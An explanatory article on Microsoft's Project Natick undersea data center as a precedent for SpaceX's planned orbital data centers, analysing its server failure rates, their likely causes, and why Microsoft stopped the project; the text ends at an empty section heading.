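# Microsoft's Undersea Data Center Project Natick as a Precedent for SpaceX's Orbital Data Centers

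## The undersea project, the orbital plan and the comparison between them

Project Natick was a Microsoft research project that put computers in sealed, unattended vessels on the seabed, first off California in 2015 and then off the Orkney Islands in Scotland from 2018 to 2020. Servers in the Scottish vessel failed at one-eighth the rate of a control group on land. Microsoft nevertheless built no more vessels, and in 2024 it confirmed that the project was inactive.

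SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company run by Elon Musk, wants to put computers in orbit, which is even harder to reach than the seabed. In January 2026 it applied to launch up to one million satellites that would be used mainly for computing. Such a satellite, or a linked group of them, is usually called an orbital data center. On April 1, 2026, the day SpaceX filed to go public, Reuters published an article that treated Microsoft's undersea project as a warning about the orbital one.

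Project Natick and SpaceX's proposed orbital data centers both involve sealing hardware in a container and sending it where technicians can't reach it, in the hope that free cold water or sunlight will justify the difficulty of getting there. The comparison may not hold for maintenance, because a ship can lift a vessel off the seabed, reload it with new hardware and put it back, while SpaceX has no plan to do the same for a million satellites.

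### Microsoft's two vessels

In 2013 two Microsoft employees, Sean James, who had served on a US Navy submarine, and Todd Rawlings, wrote an internal paper proposing data centers in the ocean. Norm Whitaker, a manager at Microsoft Research, later read it and put together a team, which began work in 2014. Ben Cutler, who managed the project, recalled in a Microsoft Research podcast interview (2018) that the proposal had first sounded like "the dumbest idea."

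James and Rawlings were after cheap cooling. Engineers measure a data center's overhead with a ratio, power usage effectiveness (PUE):

PUE = total power the facility draws ÷ power its computers use

A data center's power usage effectiveness (PUE) is its total power use divided by the power used for computing, so the ideal is 1.0. Cutler said that old data centers had run as high as 4 or 5; at 5, each watt of computing needs four more watts for air conditioning. Natick's vessels ran at about 1.07, far below those figures but only slightly below the 1.125 or so of Microsoft's modern buildings on land. For every 100 watts of computing, the vessels used about 7 watts of overhead and the land buildings about 12.5. The vessels would therefore save about 5 percent on the total electricity bill, which on its own is too little to justify putting a data center under the sea.

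On its project page, Microsoft also stressed that undersea data centers could be close to users. About half of the world's people live within 200 km of the sea, and a signal takes about 2 milliseconds to reach a data center 200 km away and return, compared with about 40 milliseconds for one 4,000 km away. A vessel would also use no fresh water, while data centers on land consume up to 4.8 liters per kilowatt-hour. Microsoft hoped to have a vessel running within 90 days of deciding to build it. Cutler also hoped the servers would last longer. The vessel kept them about 10 °C cooler than on land, which can double the life of equipment, and they should corrode less in dry nitrogen.

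The first prototype, Leona Philpot, was a proof of concept. It spent 105 days, from August to November 2015, on the seabed about a kilometer off the California coast. It held a single server rack, with 24 computers in a third of the space. The rest was filled with load trays, banks of resistors that only give off heat, which Cutler compared to hairdryers. Microsoft was thus mostly testing whether the ocean could carry the heat away and whether a software company could work with the marine industry at all.

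Northern Isles, the second vessel, was a working data center in a steel cylinder 12.2 m long and 2.8 m across, about the size of a shipping container, so that ordinary trucks and ships could move it. Microsoft and its contractor, the French shipbuilder Naval Group, fitted it with 12 racks holding 864 standard Microsoft servers and 27.6 petabytes of disk storage. The servers had FPGAs, chips that engineers can reconfigure with software to speed up particular tasks. The vessel drew 240 kW and sat 36 m underwater, filled with nitrogen at sea-level pressure. Heat exchangers passed the servers' heat to seawater, which left the vessel about 0.8 °C warmer than it entered.

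Northern Isles drew its power by cable from the Orkney grid, which runs on local wind, solar, tidal and wave energy. Microsoft discussed connecting a later vessel directly to an offshore turbine.

Natick was a lights-out data center, meaning that it ran with nobody on site. Microsoft also left failed servers unrepaired until the hardware was retired. It planned to run the data center this way for up to five years but lifted the vessel after a little over two, on July 9, 2020. The vessel was slightly less isolated than a data center in orbit would be, because divers could reach it. Cutler explained that the team chose a depth of 36 m because divers can safely work down to about 40 m without much special equipment, and the team wanted that option in case something went wrong. A commercial vessel would have gone deeper.

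Two features of the design are important to the comparison with satellites. First, Microsoft planned to reuse each vessel for at least 20 years. The servers would stay sealed inside for their whole working lives, but every five years a ship would raise the vessel, workers would load new computers, and it would go back down. Second, a single vessel could not be expanded, so Microsoft planned to add capacity by deploying more of them.

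The project produced less evidence about speed and demand than about engineering. Microsoft reported it had confirmed that it could manufacture full-scale vessels economically and deploy them in under 90 days from decision to power-on, but it published no costs with that statement. According to the project's timeline, Microsoft chose Naval Group in November 2016, finished the design in October 2017 and put the vessel in the water in June 2018, about 19 months in all. That is not slow for a prototype, but the 90-day figure remains a projection for later copies, which nobody built.

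More than 18 groups inside Microsoft ran work on Northern Isles. In March 2020 the team turned it over to Folding at Home and World Community Grid, two projects that pool donated computing, for research on COVID-19. None of these users was an outside customer choosing where to spend money. Cutler said in 2018 that any next phase would be a pilot, perhaps with several vessels. A pilot might have shown whether such customers would pay for undersea computing, but it never took place.

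### SpaceX's million satellites

SpaceX filed its application on January 30, 2026 with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that licenses the radio frequencies satellites use. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) outlines the plan. The satellites would fly between 500 and 2,000 km up and pass data to one another by laser. They could also connect by laser to Starlink, SpaceX's existing constellation of internet satellites, which would relay the traffic to the ground. SpaceX described the system as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization," meaning one that can use the whole energy output of its star.

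The practical case is about electricity. In its March filing, *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), SpaceX proposed meeting surging demand for AI computing with the abundant sunlight and radiative cooling available in orbit. Radiative cooling sheds heat as infrared light from large panels, which is the only way to lose heat in a vacuum. Many of the satellites would fly in dawn-dusk orbits. According to *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly* (Boucher, 2026), these orbits keep a satellite above the line between day and night, so its solar panels rarely go dark.

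Natick's team wanted to put data centers close to customers and cool servers cheaply. Unlike SpaceX, it did not claim that power on land was running out. So even if customers turned Natick down, they were rejecting a different offer from SpaceX's.

SpaceX named the constellation Starmind in June 2026 (Wall, 2026, *Another 'Star' is born*). The first satellite design announced for it, AI1, has an average of 120 kW of computing power. Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, gives the satellites' length as 70 to 75 m, about that of a large airliner. Most of that length is presumably solar panel. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, is to supply the computers. According to Open Magazine's *SpaceX-Nvidia Orbital AI Supercomputer* (2026), the first satellite will carry a space-adapted version of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack-sized machine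 with 72 AI processors.

One Northern Isles vessel drew 240 kW, about as much power as two AI1 satellites. The figures are not quite equivalent because Microsoft's covers the whole vessel, but at a PUE of 1.07 about 224 kW reached the servers, which is still close to the power of two satellites. This supports the comparison, because the two units are of similar electrical size and each company planned to deploy many of its own.

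The interiors differ more. Northern Isles spread its power over 12 racks, or 20 kW each. If AI1's 120 kW all feeds one rack-sized machine, that machine would produce six times as much heat as a Northern Isles rack, and its failure would take six times as much capacity offline. Microsoft ran only one Northern Isles, while a million satellites of AI1's design would supply 120 gigawatts of computing, the equivalent of about half a million. Microsoft's experience therefore provides some evidence about how a sealed unit behaves, but very little about making and replacing hundreds of thousands of them.

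### Where the plan stood in December 2026

The FCC approved Starmind on November 25, 2026, the first US authorization of its kind. The agency granted part of the application and deferred part, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026). Szondy puts the authorized altitudes at 500 to 1,002 km, with the upper limit about half what SpaceX had requested. SpaceX had also asked for an exemption from the usual schedule for deploying satellites, but the FCC set generous deadlines instead. According to Smith's *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026), SpaceX must deploy one satellite by November 25, 2033, a tenth of the total by the same date in 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040.

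The early deadlines are easy to meet, but going from half the constellation to all of it in two years would mean launching about 685 satellites every day. SpaceX has more than 11,000 satellites in orbit, according to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026), so it would have to launch the equivalent of its current fleet about every 16 days. Newsweek also reported that the authorization does not specify whether SpaceX must launch all one million, so the number is best read as a ceiling.

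SpaceX plans to start before 2033. At the start of October, Griessel (2026) reported in *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner* that computing by satellite could arrive by 2027, which fits the plan Open Magazine described for a first AI1 late that year. As of early December 2026, there was no public report of an AI1 in orbit. Its performance figures all still come from the design, whereas Northern Isles operated for two years.

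SpaceX went public in June 2026, in an offering that Reuters had thought could raise up to $75 billion, and Musk has said the money will help pay for the orbital plan. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, put the company's AI revenue at $7.6 billion for the third quarter, nearly triple the earlier figure and more than Starlink brought in. Some of that revenue came from leasing computing power. Since no AI1 satellite has flown, all of it came from computers on the ground. The revenue is good evidence that SpaceX can find buyers for computing, but it doesn't yet show that any of them would pay extra, or accept less, to have it done in orbit.

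Other companies have similar plans. Smith cites a list of nine kept by the Secure World Foundation, which studies the sustainable use of space. Five are American, and only SpaceX has FCC approval. The foundation and the American Astronomical Society objected to the scale of SpaceX's proposal, citing the effects of so many satellites burning up in the atmosphere and the damage to astronomy. The FCC replied that environmental and astronomical effects were outside its jurisdiction.

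Gregory Radisic, a lawyer who teaches at Bond University's center for space law, told Newsweek that at this scale even a very small failure rate could leave thousands of dead objects in orbit. If 1 percent of a million satellites failed and could not steer themselves down, there would be 10,000 of them. By contrast, a failed server in Natick's Northern Isles data center stayed in its rack and posed no hazard to anything else.

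### The Reuters argument

Joe Brock, who wrote the Reuters article, relied on two kinds of people. Two unnamed sources with knowledge of Natick told him why Microsoft had given up on undersea data centers. Five data-center specialists then told him that what went wrong there was a cautionary tale for SpaceX. Their argument comes down to five claims:

1. Undersea vessels and data-center satellites are both modular units that are expensive to deploy.
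2. Nobody can repair, expand or upgrade a unit once it is in place. AI chips improve every year, while an operator might replace a vessel or a satellite only every five to seven years.
3. Customers were not interested in scaling up undersea data centers. They preferred to expand on land, where upgrades were cheaper and quicker.
4. The economics were poor. Building under the sea cost more than building on land, and bringing the cost down through mass production would have taken tens of billions of dollars.
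5. All of this is likely to be harder in space. Roy Chua, founder of the research firm AvidThink, pointed to unresolved questions about cooling, to the price of rocket launches and to the effect of the space environment on AI chips.

Brock supported the last point by citing analysts who say that launch costs would have to fall from the low thousands of dollars per kilogram to the low hundreds before orbital data centers could be profitable. Brock also cited the research firm MoffettNathanson, which estimated that a million AI satellites would cost trillions of dollars.

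The evidence for these claims varies in kind. Anyone can check from the designs whether a unit allows repairs. The accounts of weak demand and poor economics describe past events, but they come from two people whose names and positions readers do not know. The claim that space will be harder is a forecast. Two of the objections are also linked. According to Brock's sources, customers stayed on land largely because they could upgrade there, so the difficulty of upgrading explains much of the weak demand. A cheap way to replace old hardware would therefore weaken both objections, and a company without one would probably face both problems again.

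The article also makes Natick look more like a satellite than it was. Brock called the design "locked-for-life" and wrote that SpaceX would replicate it in orbit. That description fits the servers but not the vessel, which Microsoft planned to raise and refill every five years. A satellite operator on the same schedule would have to build and launch a whole new spacecraft, including its solar panels, each time the chips went out of date. This difference strengthens the article's warning, because Microsoft did not go ahead even though it could have reused the vessel.

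Brock also misdated the main experiment, writing that Microsoft lowered a data center the size of a shipping container onto the seabed off Scotland in 2015. The 2015 test was Leona Philpot, off California, with one rack mostly full of heaters. The container-sized vessel, Northern Isles, went into the water off Orkney in June 2018. The error matters a little because it makes Natick look like one long trial of a finished product, when it was a short proof of concept followed almost three years later by a single prototype. It also places Microsoft's main experiment longer before the AI boom than it was.

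Microsoft's stated position is not quite as final as the article's account of abandonment. A spokesperson told Brock that the company has no data centers in the water but will keep using Natick as a research platform to study reliability and sustainability. Research would therefore continue without a product, which is consistent with the sources' account but does not confirm the reasons they gave.

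### Musk's replies

SpaceX did not answer Brock's request for comment, so the replies in the article are positions Musk had already taken on orbital computing in general, none of which addresses Natick.

The first is that launch will become far cheaper and AI chips more resilient, and that together these changes will deal with radiation, heat and the frequent replacement of hardware. Cheaper launch matters more. It would lower the cost of putting up a satellite and of replacing an outdated one, and would make it easier to carry the large panels that shed heat. It also answers the complaint about upgrades, which is central to the Reuters argument, because SpaceX would send a new satellite instead of repairing the old one. Microsoft, by contrast, was developing nothing that promised to make ships and cables ten times cheaper.

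The answer therefore depends on Starship, the fully reusable rocket that SpaceX is developing to carry much heavier loads than its current Falcon rockets. In April, Brock described it as years behind schedule, with 11 suborbital test flights since 2023, some of which ended in explosions. Starship has since reached orbit. It did so first on September 28, 2026, and released 26 Starlink satellites before an engine problem cut the flight short, according to Hill (2026), in *SpaceX's Starship Reaches Orbit, Cuts 10-Hour Mission Short After Engine Issue*. Another test flight followed on November 14, according to Neenan (2026), in *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*. MoffettNathanson estimates that Musk's goal would take 3,000 Starship launches a year, or about eight a day, and Starship is still very far from that rate.

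Musk's other reply is that demand for AI will quickly outstrip Earth's energy resources. He expects AI to be needed for a world in which robots outnumber people, every car drives itself and space travel is routine. If he is right, customers will use orbital data centers because they have no alternative. Tim Farrar, a satellite analyst at TMF Associates, called this view "unrealistically negative about Earth." He would judge orbital data centers by whether they make economic sense compared with building more capacity on the ground. Chua listed ways to add that capacity: more efficient chips, better water recycling, more solar power and small nuclear plants.

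Musk and Farrar disagree more about the availability of power and permits on land than about satellites. If these become scarce enough, an orbital data center can attract customers despite its high cost. Natick never tested this, because Microsoft's customers always had a cheaper site on shore.

Some of the skeptics in the article don't think the idea is hopeless. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which is to supply the first satellite's computers, said in February that the economics were unattractive for now and that the industry should work on the ground first. He treated orbit as a longer-term engineering challenge. Claude Rousseau, a research director at the consultancy Analysys Mason, expects a niche business serving customers already in space, such as military satellites and space stations. Those customers would not need a million satellites, but they produce their data in orbit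 and have limited capacity for sending it down, so a nearby computer would reduce the amount they had to send, which a cheaper computer on Earth could not do.

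## The field experiment: how often Natick's servers failed

Natick's servers broke down far less often than servers on land, which is the main reason to treat the project as a precedent for running computers where no technician can go. The Reuters article does not claim that the servers were unreliable. The evidence comes from a single comparison in which 14 machines failed in total.

The trade publication DCD gives the full counts. Microsoft left 855 servers on the seabed in Northern Isles for 25 months and eight days. It kept a control group of 135 servers in a couple of racks at an ordinary data center, beside hardware that ran its Azure cloud service. Six servers failed under the sea and eight failed on land.

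| | Under the sea | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 855 | 135 |
| Failures in 25 months and eight days | 6 | 8 |
| Share that failed | 0.70% | 5.9% |
| Share failing per year | 0.33% | 2.8% |
| Share failing in five years, if the rate held | 1.7% | 14% |

The land servers failed 8.4 times as often, which Microsoft rounds to eight. Microsoft's current page about the experiment, *Project Natick*, still gives only the ratio. The last row of the table is an extrapolation because Microsoft lifted the vessel about two-fifths of the way through the planned five years. Nobody knows whether the servers would have started to wear out in years three to five.

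The five-year figures help show how much Natick's lower failure rate would matter to an operator who can't make repairs. If servers fail at a steady pace and are never replaced, the average loss over the period is half the final loss, or about 7 percent of capacity at the land rate and less than 1 percent at the undersea rate. Installing roughly 8 percent more servers at the start would make up for the larger average loss. Running ordinary servers like these without repairs therefore looks tolerable even at the land rate, though AI chips may fail at quite different rates.

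### How much of the gap could be luck

Eight of the 14 failures occurred on land and six under the sea. If the sea had made no difference, the expected split would have been about two on land and twelve under the sea, based on the sizes of the two groups. Luck alone would produce at least eight failures on land about once in 7,000 tries, so the undersea servers were almost certainly more reliable than the control group.

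It is much harder to say by how much. The usual 95% interval for a ratio of two failure rates is:

8.4 × e^(±1.96 × s), where s = √(1/6 − 1/855 + 1/8 − 1/135) ≈ 0.53

This gives a range of about 3 to 24. Almost all of that width comes from the failure terms, 1/6 and 1/8. The terms for the number of servers are tiny, so a bigger vessel would have narrowed the range only by producing more failures. If two more servers had failed under the sea and two fewer on land, the ratio would have been less than 5.

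Even this interval is probably too narrow, because the formula assumes that servers fail independently. The control servers sat together in a couple of racks, where one faulty power supply or careless repair could have damaged several at once. If a single event had caused five of the eight land failures, there would be only four independent failures on land, and the bottom of the interval would fall to about 1.2, which would still favor the undersea servers, but only slightly.

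Microsoft's project site lists 864 servers, while DCD counts 855, and neither explains the difference. If Microsoft used the other nine for something else, dividing the six failures by 864 only raises the ratio from 8.4 to 8.5. If the nine were left out of the count because they broke, for instance on the journey to Orkney, then 15 of 864 servers failed and the ratio falls to 3.4. Nothing published suggests that they broke.

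Several outlets misreported the result. Hellard's *Microsoft retrieves underwater data centre after two years* said that eight of the 864 undersea servers had failed, and TechRadar's *Microsoft's deep sea experiment just revealed some very shocking server data* said eight of 855. Both probably mistook the number of failures on land for the number under the sea. ITPro, which published Hellard's article, later printed the correct figures in *Microsoft scrapped its 'Project Natick' underwater data center trial*. *Microsoft no longer sinks servers in the sea*, from the German technology site heise, gave the right counts but miscalculated the failure rates as 0.59 and 0.07 percent, each a tenth of the correct value.

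### What the control group was

The meaning of the eightfold gap depends on the control group, and accounts of that group conflict. Data Center Knowledge's *Why Microsoft Thinks Underwater Data Centers May Cost Less* (2018), based on an interview with Cutler, reported that the team had built a land version of the capsule, partly as a control. If the 135 control servers had been in a sealed, nitrogen-filled capsule, both groups would have run in nitrogen, so nitrogen could not explain the difference.

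DCD's version is more likely to be right. DCD reports that the control servers were in ordinary racks exposed to oxygen, and Microsoft's explanations of the result only make sense if they were. If so, the land capsule was presumably a separate test. Unfortunately, Microsoft has published no results from it. A sealed capsule on dry land is close to the experiment needed to show whether the sea mattered.

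Microsoft has offered the same few explanations but has changed its mind about which matter most. Before the results came in, Cutler expected benefits from dry nitrogen, cold and steady temperatures, and leaving the machines alone. When Microsoft announced the results in September 2020, its team thought the main causes were the nitrogen and the absence of people. A later Microsoft article about liquid cooling, citing preliminary analysis, attributed the servers' reliability mostly to the lack of humidity and of oxygen's corrosive effects, and did not mention the absence of people. DCD, reporting the end of the project in 2024, said Microsoft had pointed to steady temperatures.

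### Nitrogen and dry air

Cutler expected the dry nitrogen to prevent corrosion, especially of the connectors. A sealed vessel also keeps out the dust and pollutants that get into a building.

The best evidence from land supports the part about moisture. *Environmental Conditions and Disk Reliability in Free-Cooled Datacenters* (Manousakis, Sankar and colleagues, 2016) followed 1.07 million disks in nine Microsoft data centers for between 18 months and four years. Some of the buildings used free cooling, in which fans blow filtered outside air over the servers. This is cheap, but it exposes the servers to changes in outside temperature and humidity.

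Relative humidity affected disk failures much more than temperature did, and disks accounted for 89 percent of all component failures on average. The extra failures in humid conditions came largely from the disks' controllers and adapters, the only parts of a drive that the surrounding air can reach. The researchers also saw many corroded parts at two humid data centers they visited.

In humid buildings, servers with disks at the back of the case had significantly fewer disk failures. Air usually reaches the back after passing over hot processors, so it is warmer but has a lower relative humidity. This suggests that moisture was a greater danger to the disks than heat.

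The study is independent of Natick, although not of Microsoft, which supplied the data and employed some of the researchers. All nine data centers contained ordinary air, so the study provides some evidence about the effect of removing moisture but none about removing oxygen. Dry air, which technicians can breathe, might provide most of the benefit of dry nitrogen.

Some evidence suggests that corrosion was not the main cause. *Qualitative Study of Cumulative Corrosion Damage* examined a modular data center that used outside air with high levels of corrosive contaminants. None of its servers failed in four years. At the control group's rate, about one server in nine should have failed in that time, and a module with only about 25 servers would have had about a 5 percent chance of no failures. Either the result was luck, or polluted air alone does not produce a failure rate like the one Microsoft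 saw on land.

Microsoft has not said what kind of building housed the 135 servers. It was plausibly free-cooled, because Microsoft's modern buildings have a PUE close to the 1.12 that Manousakis and colleagues assumed for free cooling. If it was also in a damp climate, part of the eightfold gap would be due to that building's weaknesses, and a drier data center on land would have had a failure rate closer to the vessel's. Manousakis and colleagues also found that disk failures clustered in humid periods, which is another reason to doubt that the eight failures on land were independent.

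### No people

Cutler told Data Center Knowledge that "when people fix things they're also likely to cause some other problem." This is reasonable, since a technician who replaces one disk may loosen a cable on the next machine. The control servers shared a room with Azure hardware that staff had to maintain.

Cutler said there was a lot of data on this but did not cite any. Microsoft has not reported how often anyone touched the control servers or whether any of the eight failures followed a nearby repair. Both would be easy to check, since each visit by a technician normally leaves a work order.

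The undersea servers did get some rough handling in transit. Inside the vessel, they traveled by truck from France, by ferry across the Channel, by road the length of Britain, by another ferry to Orkney and finally by barge. Only six failed in two years after that journey, which suggests that movement alone does little harm to this equipment. People reaching into a running rack could still damage it, but of Microsoft's explanations, this one has the least published evidence.

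### Cold and steady temperatures

The air entering Natick's servers was 12 °C, about 10 °C cooler than on land. Cutler's rule of thumb in the Microsoft Research podcast implies that this difference could have doubled the servers' life. If a doubled life means a halved failure rate, the rule can explain a failure rate half that on land.

At the control group's rate, about 51 of the 855 undersea servers would have failed. If the cold halved that number, 25 would have failed. Only six did, so something else must have reduced failures about another fourfold. The vessel would have had to be about 31 °C cooler than the land data center for cold alone to explain the 8.4-fold gap. Even a threefold gap, the low end of the interval, would require a difference of 16 °C.

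The rule is a simplified form of the Arrhenius model, which engineers use to estimate how much faster a device fails when it is hotter:

acceleration factor = e^[(Ea/k) × (1/Tb − 1/Te)]

Here Tb is the device's baseline temperature and Te its elevated temperature, both in kelvins, k is Boltzmann's constant (8.62 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin), and Ea is the activation energy, which measures how sensitive the device is to heat. Between 12 °C and 22 °C, a doubling of the failure rate corresponds to an activation energy of about 0.5 electronvolts, and an 8.4-fold increase to about 1.5. Both numbers are rough because chips and disks run hotter than the air around them, but the second is about three times the first whatever temperatures are used. Cold could therefore explain the whole gap only if these servers were about three times as sensitive to heat as Cutler's rule implies.

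The rule may also overstate the effect of temperature. Manousakis and colleagues found earlier studies of temperature in data centers inconclusive. Two teams found that temperature affected disk life less than engineers expected, while another found a significant effect. If the first two teams are right, cold explains even less of Natick's result than a factor of two.

Steady temperatures might have helped the servers separately from the cold. Spencer Fowers, a member of the Natick team, told Hellard that temperature swings between night and day or summer and winter can make components fail. One of the earlier land studies gives this some support. It found that variation in temperature mattered more than the average temperature for a common disk fault that makes parts of a disk unreadable. But in the nine Microsoft data centers, disks failed less often where temperatures varied more. Manousakis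 and colleagues attributed this to humidity, because the largest swings tended to come when the air was dry. Any harm from the swings themselves was too small to show in the data.

Cold and dryness also interact, so neither has a fixed share of the credit. Cooling air raises its relative humidity. Ordinary air at 22 °C and 50 percent relative humidity reaches about 94 percent when it cools to 12 °C, close to the point where water condenses on metal. The cold was safe for Microsoft's servers because the gas in the vessel was dry. If Microsoft had sealed in ordinary room air and cooled it to the same temperature, the cold might have made the servers less reliable.

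### Why the causes remain tangled

The two groups of servers differed in gas, humidity, human contact and temperature. To separate the effects of just three causes (the dry nitrogen, the lack of people and the cold), Microsoft would have needed up to eight groups, one for each combination.

Those groups would also have had to be large. If cold alone halved the failure rate over two years, from 5.9 to 3.0 percent, an experiment would need roughly 750 servers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That is almost as many servers as Northern Isles held, and the entire control group had 135. Microsoft built the vessel to learn whether an undersea data center would work, and the comparison was adequate for that purpose.

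Some other differences could have pushed the result either way:

- **Workload.** The users of the undersea servers are known, but there is no public account of what the control servers did. Busy machines run hotter and wear their disks more, so an idle group would have had an advantage.
- **History.** The undersea servers were not new. They came out of an Azure data center, and Cutler mentioned people who had refurbished them, a process that tends to weed out weak machines. DCD's description of the control group as the "remaining" 135 servers suggests that all 990 came from one batch, but not that they all went through the same refurbishment.
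- **Power.** Fowers said the vessel ran well on a grid that most land data centers would consider unreliable. If poor power damages servers, the undersea group did well in spite of it.

The definition of a failure may matter more than any of these. In the study of nine data centers, Manousakis and colleagues counted a component as failed the first time it had a fault that needed a technician, even if it worked again afterward. Under that rule, a disk with a few unreadable sectors could count. Each Natick server had 32 terabytes of disk storage, presumably spread over several drives, and disks are the parts most likely to fail. Six failures in two years is a remarkable record if one bad disk counted as a failed server, but less impressive if a server counted only when it stopped working completely.

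Microsoft would also have had to apply the same definition of failure in both places. A failed server under the sea stayed offline, while on land a technician might replace a disk and return the server to work within a day. It is unknown whether Microsoft counted such a server among the eight failures.

### The analysis that never appeared

Microsoft collected material that could have settled some of this. Before opening the raised vessel, the team sampled the gas inside through a valve. Fowers wanted to know whether fumes from cables and other equipment had changed the atmosphere over two years. The team then sent a handful of failed servers and their cables to Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, Washington. If the team examined the eight failed control servers in the same way, corroded contacts in them would have pointed to the air on land. Microsoft also used software to look for links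 between the undersea machines' environment and how long they lasted.

"We have to figure out what exactly gives us this benefit," Fowers said in the 2020 announcement. The project's timeline ended with a promise of more information soon.

Microsoft appears never to have published the analysis. Its list of Natick publications has only two entries. One is an article by Cutler and Fowers in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* from February 2017, more than a year before Northern Isles went into the water. The other, dated December 2022, has a technical report number but is an episode of a Wall Street Journal news podcast, *Could Underwater Data Centers Make Cloud Computing Greener?* (2022). Microsoft's current project page adds no findings about the failed parts or the gas.

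The remaining explanation comes from the sentence about preliminary analysis in the article on liquid cooling. It agrees with the land study on humidity and is a better guess than the others. Without a count or description of the corroded parts, outsiders can't tell how strong the evidence for it was.

### Whether the benefit needs the sea

Hackaday's *Underwater Datacenter Proves To Be A Success* (2020) asked why racks shouldn't be sealed in nitrogen on land, if nitrogen is the reason so few servers failed. It answered that the sea reduces the cost of cooling. Two years earlier, Cutler had said that filling a space with nitrogen would be "really easy to replicate on land." Nitrogen is cheap to produce because it makes up about 78 percent of the air.

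Older data center designs can already keep the air around servers dry. Manousakis and colleagues describe two that never mix outside air with that air and can control temperature and humidity precisely. One relies on chillers, which are large refrigeration machines. The other cools its water in towers and runs chillers only when the weather is too warm.

| Design | Typical PUE | Cooling equipment, per watt |
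|---|---|---|
| Chillers | 1.7 | $2.50 |
| Cooling towers, with chillers as backup | 1.19 | $2.80 |
| Free cooling with outside air | 1.12 | $0.70 |

A land operator can have dry, steady air, but must pay several times as much for the cooling equipment and somewhat more for electricity. Natick's vessel kept its servers sealed, dry and cold at a PUE of about 1.07, better than any of the three. The sea probably provided an inexpensive way to cool the sealed vessel, while most of the reliability came from sealing it.

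Microsoft's own engineers seem to have doubted that cold was the main reason Natick's servers lasted. The article on liquid cooling describes a tank at a data center in Quincy, Washington, where servers sat in a fluid that boiled at 50 °C. Husam Alissa, an engineer on that project, said "We brought the sea to the servers" and expected them to last as well as Natick's had. Fluid carries heat away from chips much better than air does, so the comparison with Natick's 12 °C air is not exact. Still, someone who thought cold was the main cause would be unlikely to expect the same reliability at 50 °C. Alissa made his prediction when only one tank was running and there were no failure counts to support it.

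An orbital operator could also build a sealed box without oxygen, damp or technicians, but would not have cold seawater around it. If the box accounts for most of the reduction in server failures, more of Natick's result could carry over to satellites.

According to heise, Microsoft does not want to test nitrogen-filled rooms in its land data centers because operators handle AI servers too often, to add capacity or replace parts. The article quoted nobody for this, but frequent access does conflict with a nitrogen atmosphere, since each visit would mean letting air in or sending people in with breathing equipment.

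The savings would also be small. Manousakis and colleagues calculated that free cooling saves far more on buildings and energy than it costs in additional broken hardware, and that software can hide the failures from users by moving work to other machines. A land operator may therefore choose damp air, knowing that it ruins disks, and replace the ones that fail. This requires access to the disks, so the reliability Microsoft achieved is most valuable where nobody can make repairs.

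## Company statements and insider accounts: why Microsoft stopped

Microsoft has never published a detailed reason for ending Project Natick. The two unnamed people who spoke to Brock in 2026 said undersea data centers cost too much and attracted too few customers. Six years earlier, Microsoft had called the concept economically practical. How seriously to take the Reuters warning depends partly on whether both accounts can be true.

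### What Microsoft said up to 2020

Sean James, who first proposed the idea, hoped to save on construction as well as cooling, according to *Dunking the data center*, a 2017 *IEEE Spectrum* article by Cutler and Fowers. By June 2018, when it deployed Northern Isles, Microsoft was describing Natick as applied research into whether offshore data centers were economically viable. One of its goals for the second vessel was to understand total cost of ownership, which covers everything from manufacturing a data center to recovering it at the end of its life.

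Peter Lee, the vice president whose group ran the project, called it a moonshot that might never reach its goal but would produce useful spin-offs. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was more confident. Later in 2018, he told a London audience that undersea sites were how the company wanted to think about "the future of data center regions and expansion," according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft CEO Nadella*.

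Microsoft also showed a design for a third generation, which was never built. ServeTheHome's *Microsoft Project Natick Gen 3 Undersea Azure AZ* describes a steel lattice less than 300 feet long that would hold 12 cylinders with a combined capacity of about 5 megawatts. Each cylinder would have had roughly 70 percent more power capacity than Northern Isles.

In September 2020, after raising Northern Isles, Microsoft announced that the project had proved the concept logistically, environmentally and economically practical. The only economic evidence came from Cutler, whose model estimated how many servers a vessel could lose over time and still be "at least at parity with land." Northern Isles lost considerably fewer than that. *Microsoft hails success of its undersea data center experiment* (Meyer, 2020), published in Fortune, reported Microsoft's conclusion without qualification but gave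 no costs.

Cutler was more guarded about what would happen next. In 2018 he had expected any further phase to be a pilot. Now he said that the team had done what it needed to do and that Natick was available to the company "if it is appropriate." That left the decision to adopt it with the business. The closest thing to a buyer was a group in Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, that served customers who needed "tactical and critical" data centers in unusual places. William Chappell, the vice president responsible for that group's work, was interested in secure communications and machines that needed no human touch. This market is much smaller than the coastal cities Nadella had in mind.

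Microsoft appears to have raised the vessel, Northern Isles, in 2020 as planned rather than cancelling the experiment early. It had designed the vessel for up to five years without maintenance, but Microsoft (2020) gave the goal of the experiment as two years on the seabed. In the same account, Mike Shepperd, an engineer on the team, called Natick's size and scale "a viable blueprint for datacenters of the future." Microsoft has since added a note that it can't verify whether such old stories still reflect its situation.

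### What changed in 2024 and 2026

Noelle Walsh, who ran the division that builds and operates Microsoft's data centers, ended the uncertainty in 2024 when she told DCD, "I'm not building subsea data centers anywhere in the world." She added that her team had worked on Natick "and it worked." She did not mention cost or customers, and came closest to giving a reason when she said that Microsoft liked to try things out but had become "very focused."

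In 2024, Microsoft's press office gave DCD a statement about a research platform. Brock printed the same statement two years later, but without the final words, "for example with liquid immersion." Microsoft may have lost interest in immersion, or Reuters may have shortened the quotation. Either way, the statement is poor evidence of current research because the press office has reused it for two years.

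Microsoft's website is also inconsistent about whether Natick has ended. On the public project page, Microsoft still writes that Natick "explores" undersea data centers. But in the page's underlying record, which Microsoft last modified in September 2026, the project's archive status is "complete." The "complete" status fits better with Walsh's account and with the absence of any new vessel.

### How far to trust each account

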